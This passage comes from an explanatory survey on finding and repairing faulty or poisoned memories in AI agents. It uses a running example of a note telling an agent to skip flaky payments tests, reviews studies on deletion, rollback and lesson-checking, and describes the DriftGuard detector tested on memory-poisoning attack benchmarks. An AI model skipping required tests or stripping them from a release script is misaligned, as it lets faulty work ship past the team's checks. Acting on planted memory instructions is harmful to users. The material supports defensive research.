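Yang and colleagues prove that hiding entries this way never lowers the measured score, because the program can always return to the full context. The guarantee covers only the current question, and it depends on a score that reflects the right answer. They didn't test how the agent would do on other questions with the same entries hidden, so a team that wants to make the change permanent has to test that itself.

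### Finding the copies

Hiding a note achieves little if a summary still repeats its advice, and such copies are common. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a run in which a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns and could draw on earlier memories when writing later ones. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) counts content as deleted only when everything derived from it is gone too.

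A program can use a lineage record to find the copies. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests a procedure that retires every summary whose listed sources include the deleted record. If a summary also drew on other records, the program rebuilds it from those. The benchmark's lineage is complete by design, so its results are an upper limit for real systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that a store that compresses its entries with lossy summaries may already have destroyed the links a repair would follow. The team would then have to search for words such as "payments" and "skip", and test the matches by hiding them.

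The order of repairs also matters, because the nightly job may copy the advice again if it rebuilds the summary while the note is still visible. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by first withdrawing the faulty entry and everything derived from it. The system then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources, checks each new version, and returns it to use only if everything it depends on has also passed.

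In tests alongside MemoRepair, six memory systems that don't follow such links left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected entries available to the agent after a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a change to a tool. MemoRepair left none, but its rules guarantee this when the lineage is complete. The share of entries it could rebuild is more informative. On records of agents using software tools, it returned 22.4% of the candidates to use after a deletion and 45.1% after a correction. On MemoryArena, the shares were 5.1% and 33.1%. A team that knows the correct content of the payments note can therefore expect to save more of the dependent material by correcting the note than by deleting it.

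Some entries derived from a faulty memory should be kept because they have another valid source. For example, the summary's advice is still supported without the note if it also rests on a release policy that the team wrote. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) check for such support before they remove anything. Their method deletes the faulty entries, quarantines derived ones that have no independent source, and reruns only the steps that the new answer needs.

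Two of the method's rules could cause trouble in the payments case. The first keeps an entry if it has one valid source, even if that source supports only part of the entry. A summary that cites the test log for "flaky" could also keep "skip them". The second quarantines a derived entry only if it repeats a specific fact from the faulty one, such as a number, date, identifier or status term. Advice to skip some tests may contain none of these, so a person should read the derived entries before trusting the program's list.

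### Correcting files and conversations

By session 57, the note may have affected more than the memory store. The agent may have removed the payments tests from the release script, and the project's version history would show that edit. It may also have copied the advice into a file of standing instructions. Any conversation in which the agent read the note still contains it, so the agent will read it again if someone resumes that conversation. The release that went out can't be undone, so the team has to fix the bug separately.

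Xiao and colleagues measured how much error remains when a repair covers only some of these places. They used the same kind of dialogue as in their test of the memory and question routes, with an error at turn 3 and a single repair just before turn 6. The repair restored the memory, the conversation, or both. Over the following turns, they asked the model directly about the fact and compared its error rate with that of a dialogue that never contained the error.

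| Repair | Extra errors that remained | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | |
| Conversation (the question path) | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Repairing the memory and the conversation separately gives reductions that add up to almost the same figure as repairing both together, so the two seem to have accounted for mostly different parts of the remaining error. In dialogues held out for this check, restoring the conversation tended to help more where the diagnosis had found a larger effect through the question route, although the correlation was only 0.34.

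The experiment used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a store that the system revised after every turn. The researchers could also copy the correct state from a parallel dialogue, while a real team would have at most a backup. The proportions probably differ for a coding agent that starts each session with an empty context. For that agent, past conversations affect later sessions mainly when someone resumes them or when developers remember being told that the tests are flaky, so the team should tell those developers that the advice was wrong.

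### Rerunning the release and other tasks

With the release script corrected, the team reruns session 57 under each version of the store. These results are invented:

| Memory store | Payments tests skipped in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Note and summary in place | 14 |
| Note hidden | 14 |
| Note and summary hidden | 3 |
| Both restored | 13 |
| Note corrected, summary rebuilt | 1 |

The third and fourth rows show that the two texts together cause most of the skips, although the second row alone would suggest that the note has no effect. The remaining three skips have some other cause, perhaps the model's own tendencies, and further editing of these entries won't explain them. The difference between three skips and one is too small to show that correcting the note works better than hiding it.

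The unrelated tasks should include some close to the repair, such as releasing a component with no payments code or dealing with a different flaky test. An agent that has lost the warning might waste an hour on a random failure, and a task about spelling mistakes wouldn't reveal that. Even if the agent fails none of 30 such tasks, its true failure rate could be almost 10%.

Some failures will also happen by chance. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, an agent without memory failed 9.7% of new attempts at tasks it had usually solved before. The team therefore needs to run the unrelated tasks with the old store too, and compare the two failure rates.

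A fault can return even if the first result after a repair is correct. In 150 constructed cases about shopping, travel and customer support, the rollback method of Wang and colleagues produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a model judged and repaired the memory. Rollback also kept every harmless memory and used 41.8% fewer model calls. But when the researchers used the repaired stores again, the failure recurred at a rate of 26.6% with rollback and 12.1% with the model judge, which recomputed more of the earlier work. The payments team should repeat its reruns after the nightly job has rewritten the summary at least once.

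### Deleting or rewriting

If the payments tests are now stable, the team can delete the note. If they are still flaky, the team can change it to "payments integration tests are flaky; rerun any that fail", which keeps the useful warning and replaces the bad advice. Adding the date and source would help a later reader decide whether the note still applies. Neither repair forces the agent to run the tests. A release script that stops unless the tests have run would enforce this, and it would also catch skips unrelated to memory.

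Deleting a memory may leave its text on disk. *Forget the Lineage* reports, from a reading of the code, that Mem0 version 2.2.1 writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. Database files and backups can hold further copies. These copies are useful for debugging as long as the agent can't read them, but restoring an old backup would bring the memory back. The copies matter much more if the memory was deleted for privacy reasons.

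The team also has to deal with whatever wrote the note. If the model added the advice itself, the team can change the instructions for writing memories and rerun session 12 to check whether the model stores such notes less often.

### Letting the agent check a lesson against its source

A corrected note can be wrong too. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* describes a memory system, WikiTrace, that lets the agent check a lesson before using it. Each lesson links to a summary of why an earlier run succeeded or failed, and to the complete record of that run. The agent starts with all the lessons in its context. It is instructed to open the source run when an action fails, or when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. With these links, the agent in session 57 could have opened the record of session 12 and seen that the comment contained no advice to skip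 anything.

The researchers tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including household simulations, customer service and the use of apps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the lessons and their source runs. On tasks the agent usually solved without memory, it failed 6.5% of attempts with the lessons alone and 4.5% when it also had the source runs. A judge model attributed 26 of these failures to wrong or misapplied lessons when the agent had the lessons alone, and 13 when it also had the source runs.

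The gain from the links is modest compared with the variation between trials (standard deviations of 2.5 and 1.6 points). The version without links also lacked the instruction to check lessons, so some of the gain may come from that instruction making the agent more cautious. The agent did better even in runs where it never opened a source. A second model, GLM-5.3-flash, gained 1.8 points from the links on the three sets of tasks tested. Using the links raised the cost per task by 17%.

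In the three text-based simulations, the agent opened source runs in 22% of its attempts at easy tasks and 44% of those at hard ones. According to judge models that read its reasoning, the source changed the agent's plan in 43% of the attempts where it looked:

| What the source run contributed | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| A reason to revise a lesson | 24% |
| A detail the lesson had left out | 14% |
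| A fact no lesson contained | 4% |
| Confirmation of the existing plan | 32% |
| Nothing the agent used | 19% |

The agent scored 8.3 points higher than with the lessons alone when the source changed its plan, and 4.4 points higher when it didn't. Whether the plan changed is based on the agent's stated reasoning, and the agent chose when to look at the source, so these results don't prove that the evidence caused the better scores. In one Minecraft crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. The agent opened the successful run, saw that the method had worked and completed the task. With the same lessons but no links, it followed the wrong lesson and failed.

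### Watching for harmful influence during operation

All these repairs begin after something has gone wrong. DriftGuard, by Pan and colleagues, tries to catch a harmful memory before the agent acts on it. Rerunning the agent with rewritten memory entries takes too long while a user is waiting, so Pan and colleagues do the reruns in advance and train a small model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to predict the results.

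For each entry, the model reads the request, the session so far and the other retrieved entries. It estimates four probabilities: that removing any harmful instruction from the entry would change the agent's next action, stop an attack, prevent a rule violation, or turn a failed task into a success. If any of the four exceeds a threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the entry, and the agent continues with the new text.

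The table gives detection results on three sets of memory attacks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. The precision score is the share of flagged entries that are harmful, averaged over all possible thresholds. Random guessing would score about the share of all entries that are harmful.

| | MINJA | AgentPoison | MPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entries that were harmful | 6.4% | 10.6% | 4.1% |
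| Precision score, DriftGuard | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Precision score, Claude Opus 5 with examples | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Harmful entries found at a 10% false-alarm rate | 67% | 73% | 55% |

Because harmful entries are rare, most flagged entries would be harmless even at a 10% false-alarm rate. Only about one in five would be harmful on MPBench, and just under half on AgentPoison. Without the record of the session so far, the predictions' score on AgentPoison fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so the text of an entry isn't enough to judge its effect.

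DriftGuard worked better as a defence than one might expect from these figures. Across three kinds of attack and three other benchmarks, it cut attack success rates from 20–77% to 3–6%, and the agent completed more of its tasks in every case. Rewriting a harmless entry usually does less damage than deleting it, which may explain why the false alarms did so little harm. But when Pan and colleagues lowered the threshold until the program rewrote nearly everything, task success collapsed.

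DriftGuard added an average of 1.52 seconds and 986 tokens per task. Replaying the task for each entry was about 20 times slower. Rewriting took roughly 80% of DriftGuard's added time, and prediction took the rest. These figures exclude the reruns needed for training.

The training reruns change one entry at a time, so the model can learn that a harmful note is harmless if a copy stays in the context. The training data also came from deliberate attacks, and Pan and colleagues don't promise that the method carries over to other settings. A note that an agent wrote in good faith after reading a complaint may look quite different from a planted one. If DriftGuard flagged the payments note, the team would still need to hide the note and its summary and rerun the release to check the prediction.
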